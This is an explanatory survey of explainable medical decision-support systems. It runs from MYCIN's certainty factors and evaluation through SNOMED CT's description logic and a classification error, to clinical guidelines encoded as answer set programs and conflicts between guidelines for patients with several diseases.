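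The MYCIN rule handles this case correctly, but only because its author thought of leukaemia. Heckerman argues that when several causes share an effect, certainty factors can require a separate rule for each combination of observations to get every case right. A network computes the combinations from its tables. It also lets doctors estimate how often a disease causes a symptom, which they find easier than estimating how strongly the symptom points to the disease. The second figure depends on how common the disease is, so it can change from one hospital to another. Shortliffe, who had created certainty factors with Bruce Buchanan, concludes with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that networks overcome many of the older method's limitations.

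Networks make individual statements easier to check but conclusions harder to follow. A doctor can object to a missing arrow, or check the stated share of infected patients who have a fever against published studies. But the doctor has no chain of steps to follow, because the answer is calculated from many tables and the effect of each finding depends on the others. A program could answer WHY by removing one finding at a time and reporting how much the probability changes. For a patient with twenty findings, that would give twenty changes that need not add up to the total change. MYCIN's derivations are easier to read partly because they ignore such interactions.

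### The blinded evaluation

Despite its doubtful arithmetic, MYCIN gave good advice in the best test of it. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared its prescriptions for meningitis with those of doctors. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, making sure to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed from the same written summaries, and the researchers also included the treatment each patient had actually received in the comparison.

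Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They didn't know who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases accepted by most specialists, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
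|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

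MYCIN led the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80, from only ten patients. The result is good evidence that it matched the specialists on such cases, but not that it was better. Its 65% score looks low partly because the judges disagreed with one another. For example, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone for one patient with meningococcal meningitis. Four of the eight judges had chosen the same treatment, while the other four wanted a second drug and rejected the prescription. Like MYCIN, the hospital's own doctors covered every treatable organism, but they tended to use several broad-spectrum drugs, while MYCIN was more selective.

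Rough arithmetic was probably enough for MYCIN's task, which was to find a group of organisms worth treating rather than the single most likely one. The team found that changing a certainty factor from 0.7 to 0.8 made little difference. The judges saw only prescriptions, so the study didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone.

Doctors never used MYCIN on the wards. The team had planned a trial there but never ran it, and stopped developing the infectious disease rules in 1978. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some about results already stored on other computers in the building. The program needed expensive machines that hospitals didn't have, and it covered only a few kinds of infection. Most doctors would rather have phoned a colleague. After the first three years, only the computer science side of the project had funding. A survey had convinced the team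 that doctors wouldn't accept a program that couldn't explain its advice, but *Major Lessons from This Work* admits that it was naive to expect a demonstrated need and good performance to be enough to get the program used.

### What the rules leave out

Clancey's objection, first published in 1983, came from trying to teach with MYCIN. His program GUIDON used the rules to tutor medical students, but they couldn't learn much from them. One rule is not to give tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN's knowledge base doesn't include this reason. Stained teeth may be acceptable if the child has a dangerous infection and no other drug will work, but someone who has only the rule can't make that judgement.

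Rule 543 leaves out even more. Corticosteroids weaken the immune system, which lets bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body, including the three the rule names, cause an infection. MYCIN can print the rule but not this reasoning, and its knowledge base doesn't even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium. MYCIN also doesn't explain the order of its questions. It tries the rules for a goal in the order people entered them, so if a student asks why it considered one possibility before another, the only reason may be that someone entered that rule first.

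All of MYCIN's rules have the same IF-THEN form, but Clancey found that they have different kinds of justification. Some identify an organism by its properties, some follow from definitions or everyday facts (a male patient isn't pregnant), and others depend on causes. A doctor would question each kind differently. MYCIN let rule authors attach a justification and references to a rule, but could only print them as text.

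Adding the missing reasons is hard because every causal step can be broken into finer ones, which for tetracycline soon involve chemistry. Clancey noticed that experts often can't say why a rule they follow is correct, or give a hesitant reason that they plainly don't use when treating patients. He also doubted that rewriting the rules as causal steps would improve diagnosis, because nobody can observe most of the steps, such as a bacterium's route through the body. A memorable reason may also be false. Medical students learned that bacterial meningitis lowers the glucose in spinal fluid because "bacteria eat glucose", which helped them remember the sign long after research had discredited the explanation.

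### Deriving the program from its reasons

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compares an expert system to someone who can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The system's designers know the reasons for its steps but leave them out because the program runs correctly without them. Swartout had a computer write the program and record the reasons as it went.

The test case was an existing program from MIT that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug with a narrow margin between a helpful dose and a poisonous one. Digitalis raises the risk that parts of the heart other than the natural pacemaker will start setting the rhythm, as does low potassium or high calcium in the blood. The program lowered the dose for patients with either condition and could describe that step, but it couldn't explain why the step made sense.

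XPLAIN rebuilt large parts of it from two stores of knowledge:

1. A domain model holds facts about causes: digitalis and high calcium both disturb control of the heart's rhythm, and the disturbance can lead to ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping properly.
2. A set of domain principles holds general methods. One is, in essence, that if a finding and a drug can cause the same danger, the dose should be lower when the finding is present.
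3. An "automatic programmer" starts from the goal of giving the drug safely, breaks it into smaller goals using the principles, and searches the model for facts that fit. High calcium fits, so it writes a step that reduces the dose when calcium is high.
4. It keeps a record of which principle and which facts produced each step.

When a doctor asks why the dose is lower, XPLAIN uses this record to explain the shared danger. XPLAIN derives each step and its justification from the same facts, so they stay in agreement as long as the team regenerates the program after each change, whereas a hand-written note on a rule can go out of date when the rule changes. Most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would also work for other drugs, given a new domain model.

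This answers Clancey's objection where medicine understands the causes. Many useful rules rest only on observed associations and cannot be derived from a mechanism. A causal model can also be wrong, as the theory behind radical mastectomy was. XPLAIN would then justify a harmful step convincingly, although a cardiologist might spot the faulty cause.

In the spring of 1979, Swartout had asked medical students and fellows to try the older digitalis program and say aloud whatever puzzled them. Some asked how it calculated something or why it recommended something, and XPLAIN can handle both kinds of question. Others didn't understand the program's questions. When asked whether kidney function was stable, one user wondered if that included a patient whose kidneys were abnormal but not changing. It did, but XPLAIN can't clear up this kind of confusion, and a user who guessed wrong would get a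 carefully justified dose based on a false answer.

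## Medical ontologies and automatic classification

MYCIN had a rule about *E. coli* but no statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium. An ontology supplies such statements. With a plain list of terms and codes, a program can count the patients coded "viral pneumonia", but it can find everyone with an infectious disease of the lung only if someone has specified which codes belong in that group. Someone has to do the same for every other group a researcher might ask about. An ontology defines the terms by their properties, so a program can work out the groups itself.

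A disease's name is an unreliable guide to which group it belongs in. SNOMED International's *Pneumonia vs. Pneumonitis* explains that SNOMED CT normally reserves "pneumonia" for lung inflammation with an infection. But SNOMED CT also follows a 2025 international classification in which some interstitial pneumonias keep that name even though they involve no infection. A program that matched words would group these with the infections, an error it could avoid by checking the definitions for the property "infectious process".

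### The logic behind SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT's developers write its definitions in a description logic, a formal language for defining concepts through their relations to other concepts. Theirs belongs to a family called EL, which has very few building blocks:

| Symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| ⊤ | anything at all |
| C ⊓ D | things that are both C and D |
| ∃r.C | things that have the relation r to at least one C |
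| C ⊑ D | every C is a D |
| C ≡ D | every C is a D, and every D is a C |

The first three rows build concepts, and the last two turn concepts into statements, called axioms. Suntisrivaraporn, Baader and colleagues (2007), in *Replacing SEP-Triplets in SNOMED CT using Tractable Description Logic Operators*, define appendicitis as an inflammation located in an appendix:

`Appendicitis ≡ Inflammation ⊓ ∃has-location.Appendix`

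The ≡ lets a program conclude that any inflammation located in an appendix is appendicitis. The axiom for the left hand uses ⊑, which means only that every left hand is a body part on the left side. Every left foot is too, so a program can't recognise a left hand from these properties.

When C ⊑ D holds, D subsumes C. Classifying an ontology means finding every subsumption between its named concepts, including those nobody entered. A program that does this is called a reasoner.

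### A classification by hand

Three axioms are enough to show that viral pneumonia is an infectious lung disease:

`ViralPneumonia ≡ Disease ⊓ ∃site.LungParenchyma ⊓ ∃process.Infectious ⊓ ∃agent.Virus ⊓ ∃morphology.Inflammation`

`LungParenchyma ⊑ LungStructure`

`InfectiousLungDisease ≡ Disease ⊓ ∃site.LungStructure ⊓ ∃process.Infectious`

The properties in the first axiom come from the Dutch SNOMED CT browser, in Nictiz's *pneumonie door virus (aandoening)*. The parenchyma is the working tissue of the lung. The other two axioms are simplified versions for this example. The derivation has four steps:

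1. By its definition, every viral pneumonia is a disease, has a site in the lung parenchyma and involves an infectious process.
2. Lung parenchyma is a lung structure, so every viral pneumonia has a site in a lung structure.
3. Every viral pneumonia is therefore a disease with a site in a lung structure and an infectious process.
4. That is the definition of an infectious lung disease, so ViralPneumonia ⊑ InfectiousLungDisease.

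These steps don't use the virus or the inflammation, so they would also work for a bacterial pneumonia. *Viral pneumonia 75570004*, a page from the American code browser Find-A-Code, does place the disease under "Infectious disease of lung". It lists the site simply as lung structure, so the second step is unnecessary.

A definition can also be too strict. SNOMED International's *Description Logic Over Terminology* gives the example of pulmonary tuberculosis, whose listed properties include granulomatous inflammation. The disease can be identified by its site, the lung, and its cause, the tuberculosis bacterium. If the definition requires all the listed properties, a reasoner won't recognise a case described only by site and cause.

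### Why the logic is so small

A richer logic could express more, but classification might then take too long. In EL it takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the ontology's size. The reason is visible in the algorithm that Baader, Peñaloza and Suntisrivaraporn describe in *Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL*. It breaks the axioms into simple pieces and then applies three rules until they produce nothing new:

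1. If X is an A₁, an A₂ and so on, and everything with all those properties is a B, record that X is a B.
2. If X is an A, and every A has relation r to some B, record that X has relation r to some B.
3. If X has relation r to some Y, Y is an A, and everything with relation r to some A is a B, record that X is a B.

The algorithm adds only facts of two forms, "X is a B" and "X has relation r to some B". With *n* concepts and *m* relations, there are at most *n² + mn²* such facts, so the algorithm must stop. SNOMED CT had roughly 380,000 concepts in 2005, which gives about 144 billion possible subsumptions (*n²*), but only a little over five million held.

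The choice of "some" over "only" affects how long it can take to classify an ontology. *Polynomial-Time Reasoning Support for Design and Maintenance of Large-Scale Biomedical Ontologies* (Suntisrivaraporn, 2009) recounts that earlier researchers preferred "only", so linking frogs to green meant that frogs have no other colour. In a logic with just "and" and "only", classifying an ontology with unrestricted axioms takes exponential time in the worst case. Medical definitions such as "located in some part of the lung" rarely need "only".

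Suntisrivaraporn held back 64 of SNOMED CT's axioms and classified the rest with the CEL reasoner in just under 20 minutes. Adding the 64 axioms then took 23 seconds, so an editor could see the consequences of a batch of new definitions almost at once.

### Justifications

A justification is a set of axioms from which a conclusion follows, but no longer follows if any one of them is removed. The three axioms about viral pneumonia are a justification for step 4. A simple way to find a justification is to go through the ontology one axiom at a time, deleting each axiom if the conclusion still follows without it. The axioms that remain are a justification.

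A conclusion can have several justifications, and they can differ in size. If there are two separate routes from A to B, two from B to C, and so on for ten stages, the final conclusion has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 justifications. An editor who wants to remove a false conclusion has to break every justification for it.

Justifications in SNOMED CT are usually short enough for a person to read. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008), in *Debugging SNOMED CT Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, sampled 27,477 subsumptions from the January 2005 release. The justifications they computed had about seven axioms on average and 36 at most, and 68% of the subsumptions had only one justification. Later, *Enumerating Justifications using Resolution* reported the first computation of every justification for every subsumption between SNOMED CT's concepts.

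A justification is faithful in that its axioms entail the conclusion, but it lists premises without showing how they fit together. Someone who sees the three pneumonia axioms still has to work out the four steps. A reasoner can supply these steps as a proof, which a language model might put into ordinary English.

In *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) tested whether language models could produce entire proofs, including picking the relevant axioms. They used 350 conclusions from SNOMED CT and 140 from two other ontologies. OpenAI's o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B did well overall but struggled with complex derivations. Performance fell by up to 47% when the researchers added many irrelevant axioms, and by up to 38% when they left out necessary ones. Newer, more capable models would probably do better, but a reasoner already finds the relevant axioms reliably,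 so there is little reason to use a language model for that step.

### How amputating a finger became amputating a hand

The 2005 release implied that every amputation of a finger was an amputation of a hand. Anyone using it to search hospital records for hand amputations would also have found patients who had lost only a finger.

The error came from the way SNOMED CT represented parts of the body. Basic EL can't express that "part of" is transitive: told that the finger is part of the hand and the hand part of the arm, a reasoner doesn't conclude that the finger is part of the arm. "Is a kind of" is always transitive, so the developers used it as a substitute. They gave each body part up to three concepts:

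- the *entire* hand
- a *part* of the hand, such as a finger
- a hand *structure*, which covers both the entire hand and its parts

They could then make finger structure a kind of hand part, which is a kind of hand structure.

For injuries this gives the right answer. An injury to a finger is an injury to some hand structure, which is what people normally mean by an injury to the hand. Amputations are different, because amputating a hand means removing all of it. Medical terms usually don't specify whether they refer to the whole of a structure or any part of it. In *Representation of Part-Whole Relationships in SNOMED CT*, Seyed, Rector and colleagues cite a rare exception, "pancarditis", which means inflammation of the whole heart. Inflammation of the heart muscle is a kind of carditis but not a kind of pancarditis.

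SNOMED CT's authors had defined both amputations with the structure concepts. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn reproduce the mistake in a model ontology of 12 axioms, in which the false conclusion has one justification:

`AmputationOfFinger ≡ Amputation ⊓ ∃site.FingerStructure`

`AmputationOfHand ≡ Amputation ⊓ ∃site.HandStructure`

`FingerStructure ⊑ HandPart`

`HandPart ⊑ HandStructure ⊓ ∃part.EntireHand`

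The last two axioms make every finger structure a hand structure. Because the second axiom defines amputation of the hand as amputation at a hand structure, amputation of a finger wrongly counts as amputation of the hand. Replacing "structure" with "entire" in the first two axioms removes the error, because an entire finger is not an entire hand.

The four relevant lines are easy to find among 12, but the real SNOMED CT has 379,704 axioms. Deleting one axiom at a time hadn't finished after 24 hours. A method that discards half the axioms at a time where it can took 26 minutes and found a justification of six axioms. The fastest method first selected the 57 axioms that could matter to finger amputation, then reduced those to a justification, in about half a second. The six axioms differ in detail from the four above but show the same misuse of structure concepts.

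No reasoner would have reported the error unprompted, because nothing in the ontology contradicted it. In basic EL, a set of axioms of the form "every C is a D" is never inconsistent, however wrong it is about medicine. All such axioms are true in a world with a single object that belongs to every concept and has every relation to itself. Some extensions of EL add a symbol for "nothing", which lets an author state that two concepts never overlap. Even then, the reasoner would have detected the error only if someone had entered a statement that contradicted the false conclusion. A person had to notice that the conclusion was absurd before the justification could help locate the error.

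A justification cannot help when a conclusion that should follow does not. *Using the Abstraction Network in Complement to Description Logics for Quality Assurance* (Wei and Bodenreider, 2010) describes a missing subsumption and a duplicate concept in SNOMED CT that human reviewers found but the reasoner had not detected.

Suntisrivaraporn and colleagues proposed replacing the triple encoding with a slightly larger logic, EL+, which can express that "part of" is transitive and still allows classification in polynomial time. Their version uses one location relation for injuries, which passes from part to whole, and another for amputations, which doesn't. On the anatomy section of SNOMED CT, this cut the number of classes from 54,380 to 18,125 and the classification time from 900 seconds to 19. SNOMED CT still distinguishes structures, entire organs and parts, and SNOMED International's *SNOMED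 CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) includes an updated set of links between them.

Some later copies still classify amputation of a finger as amputation of the hand. Find-A-Code's *Amputation of finger of left hand 724377000* lists it under "Amputation of hand" by way of "Partial amputation of hand". ART-DECOR's *Amputation of hand (procedure)* shows that the hand concept no longer has a full definition, so a reasoner can't put anything under it from the body parts alone, and an author must have entered a link. If "amputation of hand" now covers removing any part of the hand, the link is correct, but the name could easily mislead a doctor.

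### What the definitions leave out

EL has no negation, so an author can define a lung inflammation with an infection but not a lung inflammation without one. If a patient's record mentions only pneumonitis, the reasoner draws no conclusion about whether there is an infection, whereas some rule-based programs treat unstated facts as false.

EL also cannot express probabilities. Most pneumonias cause consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, but SNOMED International notes that atypical pneumonias may not. An axiom has to hold for every case, so the general definition of pneumonia includes only inflammation. It cannot include how often consolidation occurs, which a doctor would want to know when considering a diagnosis.

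An ontology's definitions don't include recommendations. SNOMED CT can define a 500 mg amoxicillin tablet down to its strength, but someone still has to write the rule for which patients should take one.

### From a doctor's phrase to a concept

Doctors write "heart attack" where SNOMED CT has "myocardial infarction", and hospitals, laboratories and billing offices use different vocabularies. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from the US National Library of Medicine, links these vocabularies by assigning the same identifier to names with the same meaning. *A new paradigm for accelerating clinical data science at Stanford Medicine* (2020) describes a typical use, in which Stanford's software finds medical terms in clinical notes, attaches UMLS identifiers, chooses between possible meanings, and converts the results into concepts from the research network OHDSI.

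The Human Phenotype Ontology provides standard terms for patients' abnormal features, such as seizures or short stature, and arranges them from general to specific. A program can therefore match a patient who has focal seizures to a disease whose description mentions only seizures in general, which is useful in diagnosing rare genetic diseases.

OHDSI's common format for health records, OMOP, draws on several vocabularies. *Ontologizing Health Systems Data at Scale* (2022) lists SNOMED CT for diseases and findings, RxNorm for drugs and LOINC for laboratory tests. A 2026 tool called omop-graph treats OMOP's tables of concepts and links as a graph, and records how it gets from a phrase to a concept. Niknam-Shirvan, Loesch and Kennedy, in *An Explainable, Query-Time Latent Semantic Graph View of the OMOP Vocabulary*, set out four stages:

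1. The program collects candidates whose names match the phrase fully or partly, or whose embeddings are similar. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network gives a phrase, and phrases with similar meanings tend to get similar lists.
2. It follows links such as "maps to" and "replaced by" from non-standard concepts to the standard ones.
3. It rejects candidates from the wrong vocabulary or subject area, and records each rejection.
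4. It scores the rest. Similarity to the phrase counts in a candidate's favour, a long path through the graph counts against it, and broader concepts get a small bonus.

The worked example is a phrase from an American billing code, "Radiation treatment delivery, >/=1 MeV; complex". The closest embedding belonged to "Delivery of a fraction of complex radiotherapy on megavoltage machine", where a fraction is one session of a course of treatment. The program followed a "same as" link from there and chose the standard concept, "Megavoltage treatment for complex radiotherapy". This correct concept had ranked second by embedding similarity, so the link decided between the top two candidates.

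The recorded path lets a person check each link, which an embedding score alone does not. But a link can be wrong, and omop-graph would still follow it. OHDSI's files, for example, wrongly link the kidney test to the growth factor receptor. Niknam-Shirvan and colleagues present their example without accuracy figures, so it is unclear how often the graph improves on choosing the closest embedding.

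## Clinical guidelines written as executable rules

The treatment rules that SNOMED CT leaves out usually come from clinical guidelines, in which committees of experts review the evidence on a disease and recommend what doctors should do. Guidelines are prose documents and are often long. The 2013 American guideline for heart failure, which Gopal Gupta's group at the University of Texas at Dallas turned into a program, runs to nearly 80 pages and contains more than 60 rules.

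### From a sentence to a rule

One of those rules concerns aldosterone antagonists, drugs that help people with heart failure but can raise the potassium in their blood to dangerous levels. Chen, Salazar and colleagues (2018), in *An AI-Based Heart Failure Treatment Adviser System*, quote it in full. It recommends the drugs, unless contraindicated, for patients who meet these conditions:

- Their symptoms are in NYHA class II, III or IV, on a scale that runs from no symptoms in ordinary activity (I) to symptoms at rest (IV).
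- Their ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, is 35% or less.
- If they are in class II, they have been in hospital for heart disease before or have an "elevated" natriuretic peptide, a blood marker of strain on the heart.
- Their creatinine is at most 2.5 mg/dL for men or 2.0 for women, "or" their eGFR is above 30.
- Their potassium is below 5.0 mEq/L.

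The programmer first lists the data items that the rule needs, here eight of them plus any contraindications. For a patient in class III, the rule might then read:

`IF NYHA = 3 AND ejection_fraction <= 35 AND kidneys_ok AND potassium < 5.0 AND NOT contraindicated THEN recommend aldosterone antagonist`

The difficulty is in `kidneys_ok`. *A Physician Advisory System for Chronic Heart Failure Management* (Chen, Marple and colleagues, 2016) illustrates an earlier version of the program with a 78-year-old woman whose creatinine is 1.8, under the limit of 2.0. But the 2021 CKD-EPI equation, which many American laboratories use, converts that creatinine into an eGFR of about 28, which fails the eGFR test. She qualifies for the drug if "or" means that passing either test is enough, but not if it means that eGFR should replace creatinine wherever a laboratory reports it. A doctor can hesitate between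 the two readings, but whoever writes the code has to choose one, even if a language model drafts it.

Other words need numbers, such as a cutoff for "elevated" and a schedule for the guideline's "careful monitoring." The guideline passage also doesn't limit the age of the potassium result, so a program that follows it literally would accept one from last year.

Guidelines use words such as "consider" to indicate how strong a recommendation is. One European guideline says that doctors should consider a certain type of pacemaker if one interval on the patient's heart tracing lasts 130 to 149 milliseconds, and recommends it from 150. The programmer has to decide how the program will treat 140 and 160 differently, perhaps by listing the device as an option at 140 and prompting the doctor at 160. Gupta's group keeps the grades from the guideline it encodes, so "recommended" becomes `class_1`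 and "can be beneficial" becomes `class_2a`.

Small differences in wording can also change the logic. Under the American guideline, diuretics, which make the body shed fluid, "should generally be combined with" ACE inhibitors, which relax the blood vessels. Patients who retain fluid should not get beta blockers, which slow the heart, "without diuretics". So a patient who retains fluid but can't take diuretics can still get an ACE inhibitor, but not a beta blocker. The group wrote a separate code template for each wording, two of the seven templates it reused throughout the guideline.

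Testers should run the rule on patients on either side of every cutoff and on patients with missing results, for example with a potassium of 4.9, a potassium of 5.0 and no potassium result. Someone other than the programmer should supply the expected answers. The 2016 paper reports that the program's outputs matched "our interpretation of the rules", but a test against that interpretation can't show whether the interpretation itself is wrong, for example because someone misread an "or".

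Several standard languages exist for writing such rules. Arden Syntax divides knowledge into independent modules. According to *Knowledge-Based Query Construction Using the CDSS Knowledge Base for Efficient Evidence Retrieval*, each module has slots for the data it needs, the event that starts it, the logic and the resulting action. This suits a single alert, such as a warning when a doctor prescribes an aldosterone antagonist to someone with high potassium. PROforma can express a plan that unfolds over time, such as starting the drug, rechecking potassium after a week and lowering the dose if potassium has risen. *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?* reports that a 2003 comparison found that PROforma and six other guideline languages could all represent such plans.

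Clinical Quality Language is better for asking precise questions about a patient's record, such as "the latest potassium result from the past 30 days". It works alongside SNOMED CT and FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. *Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources, Clinical Quality Language, and Systematized Nomenclature of Medicine* used all three to write if-then statements about when doctors should order scans.

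### Conclusions that a new fact withdraws

In ordinary logic, including SNOMED CT's description logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion. If a set of statements implies that a patient should take a beta blocker, adding "the patient retains fluid" doesn't change that. In guidelines, a new fact can cancel a recommendation. The Texas program recommends a beta blocker for a patient with symptoms and a low ejection fraction. If someone adds that the patient retains fluid, it also recommends diuretics. If someone then adds that the patient can't take diuretics, it withdraws the beta blocker recommendation.

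Default logic allows for this. A default has the form

*a : b / c*

and means "if *a* is known, and *b* is consistent with everything else that is known, conclude *c*". With *a* as heart failure, *b* as "no contraindication" and *c* as "give an ACE inhibitor", the conclusion stands until a contraindication turns up.

The Texas program gets a similar effect from answer set programming, a way of writing rules in which `not X` holds whenever the program fails to prove X. This is called negation as failure. Two contraindications to ACE inhibitors are pregnancy and a history of angioedema, a dangerous swelling that can close the throat. In simplified form, with `:-` meaning "if", the rules are:

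`recommend(ace_inhibitor) :- heart_failure, not contraindicated(ace_inhibitor).`

`contraindicated(ace_inhibitor) :- angioedema.`

`contraindicated(ace_inhibitor) :- pregnancy.`

If the only recorded fact about a patient is `heart_failure`, the program can't prove either contraindication, so it recommends the drug. If a nurse then records an old episode of angioedema, the second rule fires, `not contraindicated` fails and the program no longer recommends the drug. Adding a third contraindication would take one new line and leave the others as they are.

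### What a missing result means

In answer set programming, the condition `not pregnancy` holds for a patient with a negative test, but also for one whom nobody has tested or asked. This is the closed-world reading, which treats whatever is not recorded as false, whereas the open-world reading treats it as unknown. Answer set programming can also express the open-world reading with a second negation, written with a minus sign. The condition `-pregnancy` holds only if something establishes that the patient isn't pregnant. Chen and colleagues call the two ways of writing a rule "aggressive" and "conservative".

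For an aldosterone antagonist, in a patient who meets the other conditions, the two readings differ only when the test is missing:

| Potassium result | Closed-world rule | Open-world rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | recommends the drug | recommends the drug |
| 5.8 | withholds it | withholds it |
| none | recommends it | withholds it |

Suppose a patient's potassium is 5.8, but nobody has measured it. The closed-world rule recommends a drug that will raise it further, and very high potassium can stop the heart. The derivation contains the line `not contraindicated`, as it would for a patient with a normal result, so a doctor can't tell from that line whether anyone tested the potassium.

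The open-world reading can also harm patients. Few records state that someone has *never* had angioedema, so a program that insisted on such a statement would deny ACE inhibitors to many people who need them. The 78-year-old woman got her recommendation for one only because the group had used the closed-world pattern. (A program could at least infer from her age that she isn't pregnant.)

It makes sense to decide how to interpret missing information separately for each fact. Doctors tend to record a dramatic event such as angioedema, so its absence from the record is some evidence that it didn't happen. A missing potassium result usually means that nobody did the test, so the level is unknown. The most useful response is then "measure potassium first" rather than "give" or "withhold", but the system needs another rule to produce it. MYCIN similarly prompted the doctor for information when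 its rules couldn't supply it.

The conservative pattern also led to what looks like a mistake in the 2016 paper. The guideline recommends controlling blood pressure in patients with structural heart abnormalities and no history of a heart attack or similar acute event. The condition about heart attacks only specifies which patients the recommendation covers. The printed code instead makes blood pressure control contraindicated unless the record establishes that there was no such event. Blood pressure control would therefore be contraindicated for a patient who has had a heart attack, and this could block other rules that recommend it.

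### The adviser and the cardiologists

In the 2018 pilot, the program advised on 21 real and 10 simulated patients, and cardiologists on the research team judged its advice. It made 187 recommendations for patients with symptomatic heart failure. The cardiologists agreed with 176 (94%) and found 8 it had missed. The program also made 26 valid recommendations that the treating doctors had overlooked, and left out 5 of the doctors' recommendations that didn't comply with the guideline. A computer scientist had read each patient's notes and entered the facts by hand, so the pilot didn't test whether software could extract them.

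In some of the disagreements, the treating doctors had prescribed aldosterone antagonists without results for potassium, creatinine or filtration rate. The program did not recommend the drug in these cases because its rules for it were written conservatively. The paper calls this a "double standard dilemma", because the cardiologists assumed that missing results were safe for some drugs but not for others. It proposes letting cardiologists choose, for each drug, whether the program should treat missing results as safe.

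In other cases, the program followed the guideline, but the guideline was incomplete. The program failed to recommend a blood thinner for a patient with a clot in the heart because the guideline had no rule for this, though according to the paper any physician would see the need. The program also lacked the rule that kidney failure rules out digoxin, another heart drug. One cardiologist rejected digoxin because the patient's potassium was below 4, a limit that the guideline doesn't contain. In one case, the program made the closed-world error. It recommended a blood thinner to a patient with bleeding inside the skull because the notes it received didn't mention the bleed, and a cardiologist caught the mistake.

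The program can also run backwards. Chen, Salazar and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Adherence to Heart Failure Management Guidelines via Abductive Reasoning*, start from a treatment a doctor has chosen and work out what would have to be true of the patient for it to be appropriate. The result could remind the doctor to check for a condition, but it is not evidence that the patient has it.

The 2016 version printed its reasons as a list of logical terms, which its developers admitted were hard to decipher. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2020) later produced the derivations as trees in ordinary language.

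### One patient, five guidelines

The heart-failure guideline contained little about digoxin and the kidneys because its subject was the heart. Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) showed the extent of this problem in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*. They considered a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis (weak bones) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), all of moderate severity, and combined the recommendations from each condition's guidelines.

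On the simplest and cheapest regimen that Boyd and colleagues could assemble, she would take 12 drugs in 19 doses a day, at five different times, for $406 a month. She would also have 14 other tasks, including foot checks and several kinds of exercise. If she had nerve damage in her feet, the osteoporosis guideline would still recommend weight-bearing exercise, while the diabetes guideline advises against it for some people with advanced damage.

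The drugs also interact. Naproxen, for her joints, can raise her blood pressure, weaken the diuretic meant to lower it and, in someone with high blood pressure, increase the risk of kidney failure. Her metformin becomes dangerous if her kidneys fail. Even if each guideline is correct about its own disease, a program could follow all five without error and still produce this regimen.

Writing a guideline for every combination of diseases isn't realistic. Boyd and colleagues looked at guidelines for nine common conditions, which can occur together in 466 groups of three or more. Trials seldom provide evidence for such groups. A more recent review, *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?*, examined 2,500 recommendations and found that over half lacked information about the people they applied to, the expected outcomes, or both.

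The alternative is to let a program look for conflicts. Domínguez, Prociuk and colleagues (2023), in *ROAD2H*, did this for COPD patients who also had heart or kidney disease:

1. For each recommendation, the knowledge base states the action, what it affects and in which direction. Two inhaled drugs, a beta-agonist and a muscarinic antagonist, both keep mild COPD stable. A separate entry warns that beta-agonists can disturb the heart's rhythm in people with heart disease.
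2. The program searches for contradictions and alternatives. It finds that the warning conflicts with the advice to give the beta-agonist, and that the muscarinic drug offers the same benefit.
3. It treats each recommendation as an argument that others can attack, and groups those that don't attack one another into care plans. One plan pairs the muscarinic drug with the warning, and another contains the beta-agonist.
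4. It uses stated preferences to rank the alternatives, here with the muscarinic drug first.

Five lung specialists tried the system on 20 invented patients, inside a record system used in Serbia. They agreed with one of its proposed plans 98% of the time. That is encouraging, but the system can offer several plans, which makes agreement more likely, and these patients were much simpler than Boyd's.

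The same method could find that naproxen works against her blood pressure tablets, if someone had entered that effect. It would not flag 19 doses a day, because no dose contradicts another. Whether relief from joint pain is worth a higher risk to her kidneys depends on what she wants, and the program can only use her preferences if someone asks her. Progress on combining guidelines has been slow. *Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Framework for Multimorbidity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), published twenty years after Boyd's paper, is a plan for developing and testing a framework for patients with several conditions.

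### What health services use

Hospitals used single executable rules long before they used whole executable guidelines. By 2009, several commercial record systems supported Arden Syntax, according to *A national clinical decision support infrastructure*. The most ambitious current effort is the World Health Organization's SMART Guidelines, launched in 2021. Each guideline is meant to pass through five layers: the prose, a structured description for human readers, a machine-readable version, working software and, eventually, models that tailor advice to individuals.

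The second layer is furthest along. WHO has published such descriptions for topics including pregnancy care, HIV, tuberculosis and immunisation, but its list, with entries up to March 2026, still marks some of the digital components as not available. In *Authoring a DAK*, WHO tells writers to aim for content that fits 80% of settings across countries, so each country has to adapt that content before building software.

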